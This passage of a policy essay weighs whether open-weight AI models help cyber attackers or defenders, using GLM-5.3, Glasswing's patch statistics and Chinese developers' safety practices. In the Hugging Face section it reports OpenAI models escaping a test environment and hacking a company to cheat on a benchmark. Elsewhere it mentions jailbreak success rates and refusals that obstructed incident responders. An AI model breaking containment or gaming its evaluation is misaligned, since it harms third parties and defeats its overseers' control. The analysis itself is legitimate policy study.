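By early December, three months after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, there was no public record of the disaster that the most alarming warnings described. The $6.3 billion Binance theft was enormous for one company, but it was around 1 per cent of the damage cybercrime does in a normal year, which Saxe puts at between $500 billion and $1 trillion. Nothing in Binance's account suggests that the thieves needed open weights. Wiblin's prediction has not been properly tested, because it concerned criminals having Mythos in April.

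Lambert's statement that little had changed is less convincing after October than when he wrote it. Website owners rushed to take services offline, and he cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency response teams were under strain. He sees that strain as a sign that the system is working, but it burdens people even when the attacks fail. Most of the AI models named in those weeks were closed, though, so the episode weakens his case for calm about hacking in general more than his view of open weights.

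If AI really caused the doubling TeamT5 reported, that would be stronger evidence against the claim that little changed. It would mean that considerable harm had come from models much weaker than GLM-5.3 while public debate focused on the newest ones, and that targets in Taiwan had felt that harm well before American commentators noticed it.

Three months is also short for a serious campaign. The Binance hackers took more than four months to get from the first infected device to the money. At that pace, a group that began a similar operation with GLM-5.3 the week its weights were released would not reach its target until January 2027.

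## Do open weights help defenders as much as attackers?

Open-weight models help some defenders a great deal, mainly those who can't get the best closed models or can't use them on sensitive data. Nobody has measured whether they help attackers more. AI now lets people find flaws much faster than they can repair them, and attackers benefit while that gap lasts.

### What defenders gain

A company investigating a break-in has to handle passwords, customer records and the attacker's code. With an open-weight model, it can analyse all of this without sending it to another company.

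Open-weight models are also cheap enough to use constantly. noze explains that GLM-5.2 uses a small share of its parameters for each token, so a company could afford many checks a day instead of one big search every quarter. An agent that monitors a company's systems continuously would also have information on which programs they run and how they connect, which an outside attacker has to discover.

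Refusals can hinder even harmless security work. When ChinaTalk used Claude to prepare the transcript of its interview with Saxe, a filter flagged the text as hacking-related and moved the job to a weaker model.

Z.ai argues mainly on behalf of defenders whom restricted programmes leave out. Axios quotes the company as saying that an open world "must also have an open shield". Baptista and Chen report that its "Open Source Shield" initiative would audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to its models. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code with GLM-5.3, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

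Z.ai could have offered these services without releasing any weights, and Anthropic now has a similar one. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes free, regular scans of open-source projects by Anthropic's strongest models. In October, Anthropic also reorganised Glasswing and a related programme into three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). Fewer are shut out than in April, but defenders still need permission, which can be withdrawn. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak. A government cannot block access in this way to weights a defender has already downloaded.

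### The Hugging Face intrusion

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face and reached some internal datasets and credentials. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that the company detected the intrusion with its own alert-sorting system, which uses a language model. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

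The security team first tried a leading American closed model, which it did not name, but the model's safeguards interfered with its work. Hugging Face complained that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own infrastructure. Hugging Face fixed the flaw, removed the attacker and improved its detection. By 20 July it had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

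The next day, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and the other was a stronger unreleased model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to test them on the ExploitGym benchmark. They escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the benchmark.

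Saxe told ChinaTalk that models had escaped their confines inside OpenAI before, and that the company wrongly thought it had solved the problem. He thinks better isolation and monitoring would have prevented the attack. He describes the escape as happening during training, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it happened "during evaluation of our models", as quoted in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

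Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, used the case to defend open weights in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. He wrote that closed models had carried out the attack and another closed model had refused to help the victim, while an open model did help. Ng accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests. But he compares a model to a hammer, which can do good or harm depending mostly on who uses it, and would rather focus on responsible use than on making the tool safe.

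Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that a company under attack can't have its tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" or its account flagged. He argued that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, who ignore safeguards, and that open models are the fastest way to get those capabilities to everyone. He adds in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that no single company "working in secret" will solve AI safety.

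The refusal is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hinder a defender at a bad moment. The other half of Ng's contrast is weaker. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' refusals and then failed to contain them, which is a reason to test models more carefully. An equally capable open-weight model could have escaped from the same test. The case is therefore little evidence on whether selling access to a model is safer than publishing its weights.

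GLM-5.2 also played a smaller part than some accounts suggest. In SC Media's account, another system detected the attack before Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, though Forlini writes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to detect it. It is also unclear how much longer the investigation would have taken without GLM-5.2. Delangue's business depends on open models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before the attack.

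David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded instead that American developers should loosen their limits on tasks that Chinese models readily perform. Developers of closed models could also approve security teams before an emergency. Either change would weaken the argument for open weights based on closed models' refusals, but a company that wants to keep its logs private would still need a model it can run itself.

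### Z.ai's 2,436 findings

Z.ai's register, *披露账本* ("disclosure ledger"), has larger numbers but less detail. In August it listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including 107 rated critical and 990 rated high. The oldest dated from 1981, and the average flaw had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years.

The 53 public entries include flaws in Linux, Apple's Safari browser and the FreeBSD operating system, with CVE numbers that outsiders can look up. But the August summary gave no count of repaired flaws, so readers can't tell from it how much safer the software had become. Because most of the findings came from specialist teams, they are also weak evidence of what a small company could do with a downloaded model.

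### Glasswing's head start

Glasswing gave selected defenders nearly five months with Mythos Preview before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Anthropic reported in May that, among these defenders, Palo Alto Networks had shipped a release with more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. One partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

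Outsiders can follow only the open-source part of the work. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of its models' findings there, including those from models other than Mythos.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
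| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity. He counted only 217 vulnerabilities marked as fixed, with another 4,866 sent to maintainers and 193 waiting to be sent. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), Anthropic counts 629 flaws as patched, but the ledger gives only 217 of them the status "fixed", so both figures can be right. Depending on the figure, maintainers have repaired 4 or 12 per cent of the reported flaws. Neither figure includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft made to their own products.

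VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also points out that the number of findings marked fixed rose by only 15 between 8 September and 2 November, while duplicates rose from 2 to about 1,670. Garrity probably misreads the duplicates as confirming his earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The company labels a finding "withdrawn" if the problem was already known.

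Garrity's review found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws first, which was the purpose of the programme. The review doesn't cover the thousands of unfixed flaws, whose details are still secret, so outsiders can't check whether attackers are using them.

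### Why repairs are slow

People have to check each report, and there are too few reviewers. Anthropic calls human review the step that limits its pace. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that their processes were "bursting at the seams". Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. At that early stage, a serious flaw took about two weeks to fix on average.

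Bad reports also take up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program that much other software relies on. Of 34 Anthropic reports that his project had published by November, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine were awaiting a decision. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which it rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave only 51.3 per cent those ratings.

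Checking findings carefully before reporting them seems to help get flaws fixed. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that verifies every finding first, and he says maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 flaws it reported. But his project covers only 15 pieces of software, and checking 38,000 findings as carefully would be hard.

AI-written patches have not solved the problem either. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities. The models rarely produced a patch that closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. The sample was small and chosen for difficulty, and newer models may do better. But both models were closed models with approved security access, so there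 is little reason to expect that open-weight models of the same period would have done well.

### One unpatched machine

A defender has to find a flaw, fix it, and install the fix on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one way in. If a company has 1,000 computers and each independently has a 99.5 per cent chance of being updated in time, the chance that all of them are is less than 1 per cent (0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007).

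A programmer who blogs as jyn argues that this last stage, installing repairs, is now the hard part. Critical systems often have to be updated in person or in careful stages. A repair to Linux does not protect a power grid that still runs Windows Server 2012. GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller and cheaper relative of GLM-5.3, runs on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000, so jyn expects attacks to become easy to automate before defenders catch up.

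Breaking into one unpatched computer rarely gives an attacker everything he wants. He usually has to take several more steps, and the defender may need to notice only one. If monitoring has a 20 per cent chance of catching each of ten steps, the attacker goes undetected about 11 per cent of the time. Better monitoring that doubles the chance of catching each step to 40 per cent cuts this to less than 1 per cent (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). The calculation assumes the steps are independent, but a skilled attacker who avoids one alarm will probably avoid others too.

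Saxe thinks AI could produce this kind of improvement. He told ChinaTalk that even the largest technology companies have only dozens or scores of people following up suspicious activity, and that AI agents could do much more of it. Software makers can also run every available tool on their code before attackers see it. He believes AI has so far helped defence more than attack, and that defenders would have the advantage if they used it fully. He has since co-founded a security company, and the successes he cites relied heavily on closed models.

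Defenders also have very unequal resources. Saxe contrasts banks that employ hundreds of security specialists with regional hospitals that may have two IT workers, one of whom has picked up some security knowledge. Delangue claims that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. This holds for software that updates itself, because one fix protects every user, but not for these hospitals. The Next Web reports that Papadatos called the claim overstated, saying that a ransomware group can change its tactics within a week but a hospital cannot. He concluded that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

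Nicholas Thielman has more faith in decentralised defence. In *Freer is Safer* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, he argues against new cybersecurity regulation because officials rarely foresee new threats well, and companies free to experiment will adapt and recover faster. He cites estimates of up to $62 billion for the cost of a catastrophic cyberattack on the US, about half the damage from Hurricane Katrina. His reasoning also supports letting defenders choose and adapt their own models. It is less convincing for hospitals and local governments, which may have no money for experiments. For them, jyn recommends public funding and deadlines for repairs.

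Attackers and defenders do not benefit equally from the release of a model's weights. A bank that already uses Mythos gains privacy and perhaps a lower bill. A criminal who couldn't get approved access or bypass a closed model's safeguards gains a new capability. A hospital gains that capability too, but needs someone to run the model and install the patches. A release therefore probably helps attackers more where defenders are short of staff, and could help defenders more where skilled teams lacked only a good model they were allowed to use.

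### What it would take to measure the balance

Epoch's Firefox experiment tested only attacks, and Epoch makes no claim about the overall balance between attackers and defenders. The experiment also helped defenders in one way, because GLM-5.3 found an unpublished flaw that Mozilla then fixed.

Saxe wants governments to judge models by how attackers and defenders actually use them and by how vulnerable critical infrastructure is. For defenders, that would mean recording when someone found each flaw, when a patch came out and when most users had installed it. Anthropic's dashboard partly covers the first two but doesn't track installation. Researchers would also need to know which model found the flaw and whether the defender could have used a closed one instead, so that they don't credit open weights with work that would have happened anyway.

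For attackers, the equivalent records would cover failed and successful attempts, the model used and the harm to each victim. These are much harder to collect, especially when attackers use private copies of a model. Surveys of companies that respond to break-ins could give a rough estimate, particularly if they separated hospitals and small firms from large companies.

An especially important unknown is the share of unrepaired flaws that attackers could find for themselves. About 4,450 of Anthropic's reported findings remain unrepaired, not counting those that have been patched but that the ledger does not yet mark as fixed. If attackers with an open-weight model could rediscover 1 per cent of them, they would have about 45 flaws to work with. At 20 per cent, they would have about 890. Researchers could estimate the share by running GLM-5.3 on the same projects, if Anthropic agreed to compare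 the results with the secret list.

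## What safety measures do Chinese developers take?

Some Chinese developers test their models for hacking ability and adjust them before releasing the weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks to do this, and Moonshot kept hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. But outsiders can check little of this work, and testers easily got hacking help from GLM-5.3 once it was public. Safety practices vary so much among both Chinese and Western companies that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how careful it is.

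### Two weeks in August

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it warned that the model's hacking skills created "clear dual-use risks". In a post quoted in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, the company said selected security partners would first evaluate the model in controlled settings. It planned to add more partners later, in wording that Baptista and Chen thought echoed Anthropic's Glasswing. Z.ai also promised a "trusted access" programme that would limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users.

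DoNews's *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai also promised to harden the model before the release, to limit its potential for attack as far as possible while keeping its value for defence. This is hard because building an exploit and checking whether a flaw is serious require many of the same skills.

The delay applied mainly to the weights. DoNews reports that every subscriber to Z.ai's coding plan, which cost as little as $18 a month, could use GLM-5.3 from launch day, and that new customers could sign up. Axios, however, wrote that only selected security partners had access. Both accounts could be true if subscribers got a filtered version and partners a less restricted one. Z.ai could still monitor and ban subscribers, so giving them access was much less risky than publishing the weights.

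Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. Z.ai executive Li Zixuan said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment because of the model's advanced cyber abilities, according to IT Home's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026).

Cornelißen explains that GLM-5.3's licence lets people use, change and sell the model almost freely. But a company that hosts models for others and, together with its affiliates, earns more than $10 billion in twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before using it commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Hosting companies are a sensible place for such a check because few people own the hardware to run so large a model. However, the clause exempts smaller hosts, and a criminal with a private copy has no reason to obey the licence.

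The clause doesn't apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version that Z.ai released a day earlier under the standard MIT licence. noze reports that by 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times. Some people had already used Flash under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it.

### Did the delay make GLM-5.3 safer?

Gabriel Wagner, the Concordia AI researcher who believed this was the first such delay by a Chinese laboratory, told Baptista and Chen that Chinese risk management for open weights was "becoming more sophisticated". He spoke on launch day, before the plan's results could be known.

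Six weeks later, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found no meaningful safeguards in the released model. Simple techniques got past its refusals in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Wagner and Anthropic can both be right, because a company can manage risk more carefully than before and still release a model that helps almost anyone who asks.

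The comparison with Claude shows how much an attacker gains by choosing GLM-5.3, but it is a poor measure of what Z.ai's two weeks of hardening achieved. A hosted Claude model has filters and monitoring that downloaded weights cannot include. To measure the effect of the hardening, someone would have to test the weights from before and after it.

ExploitBench scores give rough evidence of whether Z.ai reduced GLM-5.3's ability to attack before releasing it. Japan's AI Safety Institute and CAISI tested the model after the release and got results similar to the one Z.ai had reported at launch. The three testers counted results differently, which could hide a small reduction, but the public version would be unlikely to score so well if Z.ai had sharply limited its ability. Z.ai probably changed the model's willingness to help more than its skill, and users can reverse that change with further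 training.

The day after the release, Cornelißen wrote that outsiders could not judge what the delay had achieved. He thought the delay itself was the real news, because the company usually releases models quickly.

Two weeks was also a short head start for defenders, since open-source maintainers had taken about that long on average to fix one serious flaw reported by Anthropic. Guillermo Rauch, head of the web-hosting company Vercel, said within days of the launch that his engineers had tested GLM-5.3 as a bug scanner, so some defenders did use the time.

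Z.ai acknowledged on X that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the public weights, according to Axios. Its verified-user programme can therefore restrict only people who use Z.ai's own service. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls the arrangement "temporary guardrails".

### Promises on paper

In May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, as did OpenAI, Meta, Google and Mistral. Each company agreed to publish a framework explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published in 2025 by the American evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies with such policies, but Z.ai and Mistral are not among them.

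In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments from the AI Industry Alliance of China. The companies promised, among other things, to have testers try to make their models misbehave. The commitments don't specify a level of hacking ability at which a company must withhold a model, so a signatory could release a model like GLM-5.3 without violating them.

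Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, Wagner's employer, proposed a more exact approach in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* of July 2025. For each of several dangers, including cyberattacks, it sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" to mark intolerable risk. Developers can release a model below the yellow line normally and keep monitoring it. If a model falls between the two lines, they should add protections and control who can use it. If it crosses the red line, they should suspend development or deployment.

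The laboratory also tested Chinese and Western models against these thresholds in 2025 and found that none had reached the yellow line for cyberattacks. That finding is out of date, because GLM-5.3, released a year later, can build working browser exploits.

The zone between the two lines is a problem for open-weight developers because they cannot control who uses a downloaded model. A developer that took the framework seriously would probably have to treat the yellow line as the limit for releasing weights, but the framework is voluntary.

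Chinese law requires some testing, mostly for dangers other than cyberattacks. The Cyberspace Administration of China must approve every generative AI service offered to the public there. A national technical standard from February 2024 sets a minimum refusal rate of 95 per cent on a sample of questions that a model should not answer. Most of the risks the standard lists concern content, such as subversion and discrimination, rather than working exploits.

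Chinese models refuse political requests far more readily than hacking requests. For *What's in America's Code?* (2026), Booz Allen, an American consultancy and government contractor, asked models to write code on subjects sensitive in Beijing, such as a whistleblower platform for Chinese dissidents. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports average refusal rates of 80 per cent for MiniMax M2.5, 54 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 32 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 8 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with 2 for Claude Opus 4.6.

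By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit-building tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop UK AISI and CAISI from testing it on attacks. The tests used different tasks and mostly different models, but they suggest that Chinese companies know how to train refusals and have put more effort into refusals about politics than about hacking.

This could change if regulators begin to care more about cyber misuse. In July 2026, policy analysts were already warning that China might soon change how it regulates open-weight models (Shen, 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*).

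### What the companies publish about hacking tests

Z.ai publishes a lot about what its models can do. Its model card for GLM-5.3 gives scores on three hacking benchmarks and describes the set-up for CyberGym, including the harness (Anthropic's Claude Code), the sampling settings and the absence of a time limit, which helps others repeat the test. But CyberGym measures how well the model finds flaws when asked to, and a high score is also advertising. A test of misuse would also show how often the model helps with an obviously criminal request, and whether a little further training removes its refusals.

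Moonshot came closer to publishing a test of a safeguard. It compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version trained without the restrictions and found that the restrictions reduced hacking ability only modestly. The result is more believable because it is unflattering to Moonshot. Outsiders could check the released model's score by running public benchmarks on the weights, but they would need the unrestricted version to check the comparison.

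DeepSeek described its safety testing of R1 in a paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It warned that people could jailbreak R1 and that further training could undo the protections in a public model. The safety tests mostly measured whether R1 gave harmful answers, not whether it could carry out an attack. R1 also dates from January 2025, so the tests are little help in judging how DeepSeek tested V4-Pro.

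Alibaba's May 2025 technical report on Qwen3 covers mathematics, coding and languages at length but includes no hacking tests. Later that year, the company released Qwen3Guard, a set of models that flag unsafe requests and answers. Like Mistral's Shieldstral, these models help only companies that choose to use them.

Stated measures, companies' own tests and outside tests are different kinds of evidence, and they don't always concern the same model.

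| Developer | Promise or stated measure | Tests it has published | What outside testers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Seoul commitments; hardening of GLM-5.3 before release | Scores on three hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's simulated attacks |
| Moonshot | Hacking material removed from K3.1 Pro's training | Internal hacking test with and without the restrictions | The earlier Kimi K3 attempted exploits and attacks |
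| DeepSeek | Chinese industry commitments | Tests of harmful answers for R1 | V4-Pro refused hacking tasks only occasionally |
| Alibaba | Chinese industry commitments; Qwen3Guard | General capability scores for Qwen3 | Qwen 3.6 Plus exploited unpublished flaws in Lebovic's test |

### Are Western open-weight developers more careful?

Some developers plan for what happens after release. The best example is still OpenAI's 2025 work on gpt-oss. OpenAI trained a version of the model for misuse to test how dangerous it could become, and asked outside experts to review the method.

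Meta and Google both published hacking tests of their open-weight models in 2024, two years before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3. Meta set hacking challenges for 62 of its employees, both novices and experts, and found no significant benefit from using Llama 3.1. Google's technical report on Gemma 2 included scores on hacking puzzles. The largest version solved 34 of 76 puzzles at high-school level, but only one of 13 in a harder set of Google's own.

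Mistral, a French company, at first released weights with fewer safeguards than Z.ai gave GLM-5.3. When it released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, it wrote that the version tuned to follow instructions had no moderation mechanisms. Few people took this as evidence about French developers in general, though the model was far too weak to matter for hacking.

These Western releases were also easier decisions because the models were less capable of hacking. In September 2026, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, so no Western developer had yet released one that strong. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their comparable models closed. That may have been the safer choice, but it doesn't show how well either company could protect a downloadable model of the same strength. Anyone who downloaded such a model from OpenAI could train away its refusals as easily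 as those of Z.ai's model.

Safeguards fail mostly because the models are released openly, whoever made them. Individual companies' choices explain much of the rest. DeepSeek could monitor its hosted service as OpenAI does, yet the hacker in Zhuhai apparently chose DeepSeek because it was permissive. The American company xAI also ran a closed service, but FAR.AI found its Grok 4.5 model very cheap to jailbreak.

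A developer's nationality clearly affects whether its models refuse political questions, since Chinese regulation encourages such refusals. It may also affect how much the developer publishes, because customers, journalists and researchers put more pressure on Western companies to release safety reports in English. However, Z.ai and Moonshot both introduced new measures within about ten weeks of each other in 2026, as their models became much better at hacking. OpenAI had studied worst-case misuse before releasing its own large open-weight model a year earlier. These few cases suggest that developers take more care once their models are capable enough to worry them, although Z.ai's precautions were weaker than its model's ability called for.

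### Unsafe code for the model's own users

Some people worry that Chinese models may leave vulnerabilities in software that companies use them to write. This risk is separate from helping attackers, and a model can pose it without being good at hacking. In a Booz Allen test of attacks on a network, described in The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Claude Mythos scored 80 and GLM-5.2 scored 37. Qwen3-Coder, the main focus of the worry about unsafe code, came last with 4.

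*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, October 2026) reported an experiment by Hirundo, an AI company that sells ways to remove unwanted behaviour from models. Hirundo ran its own copy of a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder. It asked the model thousands of times to build the same web service, in which users sign up, log in and store a secret, and changed only the phrase describing the customer. Hirundo then attacked each app with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, an open benchmark, and counted the app as hackable if at least one worked.

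The model built 190 apps for "a US defense contractor" and 190 for "a Chinese defense contractor". Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, reports that 70 per cent of the US contractor's apps were hackable, compared with 59 per cent of the Chinese contractor's. The difference is 11 percentage points, or about 21 apps out of 190. In relative terms, the US contractor's apps were 19 per cent more likely to be hackable (70 / 59 ≈ 1.19).

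Uren calls this difference statistically significant. It is, but not by much. Treating the apps as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 190 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 190) ≈ 0.049

The gap is about 2.3 standard errors, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 21 points. Hirundo also compared several customers and two kinds of failure, which makes it more likely that one of the comparisons shows a gap by chance. It reported that apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 per cent more likely to leak every user's secrets. When Hirundo added an instruction to write secure code, the US contractor's apps were 27 per cent more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's, but that result comes from only 70 apps per prompt.

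Hirundo also counted apps that failed BaxBench's full functionality check, because excluding them would have removed most of the model's output. A real company would have thrown some of those apps away.

Hirundo ran the model itself, so Alibaba's servers can't have caused the difference. Hirundo also modified a copy to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and all three gaps disappeared in that copy. This is some evidence that political training and weaker code are connected. But 190 apps per customer are too few to rule out a smaller gap in the modified model, and Hirundo has a commercial interest in showing that its modification works.

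The study does not show that Alibaba meant to harm American customers. A model trained to avoid certain subjects may write worse code when a request relates to them. It may also have learned associations from its training text that no one at Alibaba knew about. Luria mentions "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears, but does not settle what caused the gap. Deliberate sabotage would not easily explain why the model also gives a Chinese defence contractor a hackable app 59 per cent of the time. Repeating the experiment with American and European models of similar size would show whether only Chinese models react this way to a customer's name.

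Booz Allen had tested something similar in May 2026, with more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score was 130 per cent higher when the user seemed to work for the US government than when the user seemed neutral, while Claude's was 18 per cent lower. The 130 per cent isn't comparable with Hirundo's 19 per cent, because Booz Allen scored the flaws in the code and Hirundo counted apps that an attacker could break into. Kimi K2.5's score did not rise, and the model wrote the most secure code of the five. Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional, but it wants the US government to ban Chinese models from government work and critical infrastructure. Help Net Security points out that the firm sells AI evaluation services and government technology work.

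American models often write unsafe code too. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports an independent study of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on 200 coding tasks, funded by the security company Checkmarx. The models produced working code 83 to 95 per cent of the time, but only 24 to 36 per cent of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task tested for. Hirundo used different tasks, so the rates don't show how Qwen3-Coder compares with these models. A company that replaced Qwen3-Coder with any of them would still have to check the code for vulnerabilities before using it.

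## How do beliefs about Chinese developers shape proposals to restrict open weights?

Most proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models depend on a belief about the people who make them. Officials who think the models are copies of American ones want sanctions. Those who think the developers are careless want tests or bans. People who think Z.ai and Moonshot behave much like other companies prefer competition and negotiation. None of these policies can recall weights that people abroad have already copied. Most of the American proposals would restrict businesses that use Chinese models but hardly affect criminals who use them in attacks.

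### Four beliefs and the policies they support

| Belief about Chinese developers | Policy it supports | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| They will release whatever they build | Hardening software; bans on using or hosting their models | Nobody can count on a dangerous model staying closed |
| They neglect safety | Government tests or licences before release | The developers will not do the checks themselves |
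| Their progress depends on copying American models | Sanctions; tighter checks on American services | Less copying means slower progress |
| They respond to the same incentives as others | Competing American models; talks with Beijing | Different rewards and rules would change what they release |

Chinese developers keep some of their models closed. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, point out that ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed and that Alibaba sells Qwen 3 Max only through its own service. Z.ai's flagship was also closed in 2024. Its leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek released R1, when they saw that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money by selling access to it. Z.ai's Li Zixuan also said that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's hosted service, and that Z.ai therefore had to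 publish weights to enter the American market.

This complicates the case for an American ban. If Z.ai publishes weights partly to win American customers, a ban on using them removes one of its reasons to publish. It might then release less or look for customers elsewhere. The shortage of chips is another ordinary motive for publishing weights. An article in Tech Policy Press notes that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve users and train their next models at the same time. A company in that position loses less by letting others host its models.

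The Chinese government has its own aims, which can coexist with commercial ones. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) gives five explanations, including prestige, the wish to undercut American laboratories' revenue, and cheaper training through distillation and more efficient designs.

The charge that Chinese developers neglect safety is partly right. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of testing, but the released model still helped almost anyone who asked.

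### The June order and GLM-5.2

On 12 June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, although the order did not require this.

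Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments", LBC reported. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June and on Fable 5 on 30 June, once Anthropic made Fable 5's filters stricter. The new filters also sent some ordinary debugging work to a weaker model.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order. The Axios article *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that the model had impressed Silicon Valley by matching Opus 4.8 as an agent, while Washington was still arguing about Fable 5. An essay in Lawfare described the events of those two weeks as further proof that denying AI to rivals does not keep the United States ahead.

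GLM-5.2 came out four days after the order. Nobody trains a model of this size in four days, so the order can't have prompted it, and the release can't show whether such orders slow Chinese developers. GLM-5.2 also didn't replace what the order took away, since it only matched the older Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks.

Bruce Schneier made a better argument, which does not depend on the timing. Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026) quotes him as writing that people should assume other leading models are at most a few months behind, and open-source ones less than a year. On that view, withholding one model gives defenders a few extra months. That time can help if they use it to fix software, but this order also took Fable 5 away from American defenders for nearly three weeks.

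The episode does show how differently American law treats closed and open-weight models. Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled its models on the day of the order, which it could do because it ran the service that people used to reach them. The government had no similar way to withdraw GLM-5.2. Cheung and Wang write that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences for exporting the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

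### The distillation allegations

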